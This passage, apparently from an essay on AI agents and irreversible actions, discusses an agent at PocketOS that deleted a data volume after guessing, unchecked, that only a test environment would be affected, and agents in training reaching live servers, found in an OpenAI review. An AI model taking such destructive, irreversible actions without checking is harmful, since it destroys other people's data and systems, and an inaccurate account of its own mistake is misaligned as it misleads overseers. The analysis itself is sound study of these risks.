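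The agent at PocketOS, for example, does not seem to have been exploring. According to Leib, it said afterwards that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model's account of its own mistake may be inaccurate, but this one is consistent with the rest of the story.

Some of the negative results apply more widely. In the Heaven or Hell problem, no agent that has to choose without information can avoid the loss, however it was trained. But the agent at PocketOS could have obtained the information without deleting anything, by reading the documentation or asking someone. Railway's documentation warned that the command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data", as the employee's reply to antjanlaban shows.

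The theory is more directly relevant to training, where agents learn by trial and error. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Training usually consists of separate attempts, each with a fresh start. If an agent can reach live systems during an attempt, the restart resets its task but does not undo changes to other people's servers. The training algorithm treats a mistake as fully reversible when only part of it is. Damage to those servers affects what the agent learns only if the reward includes it.
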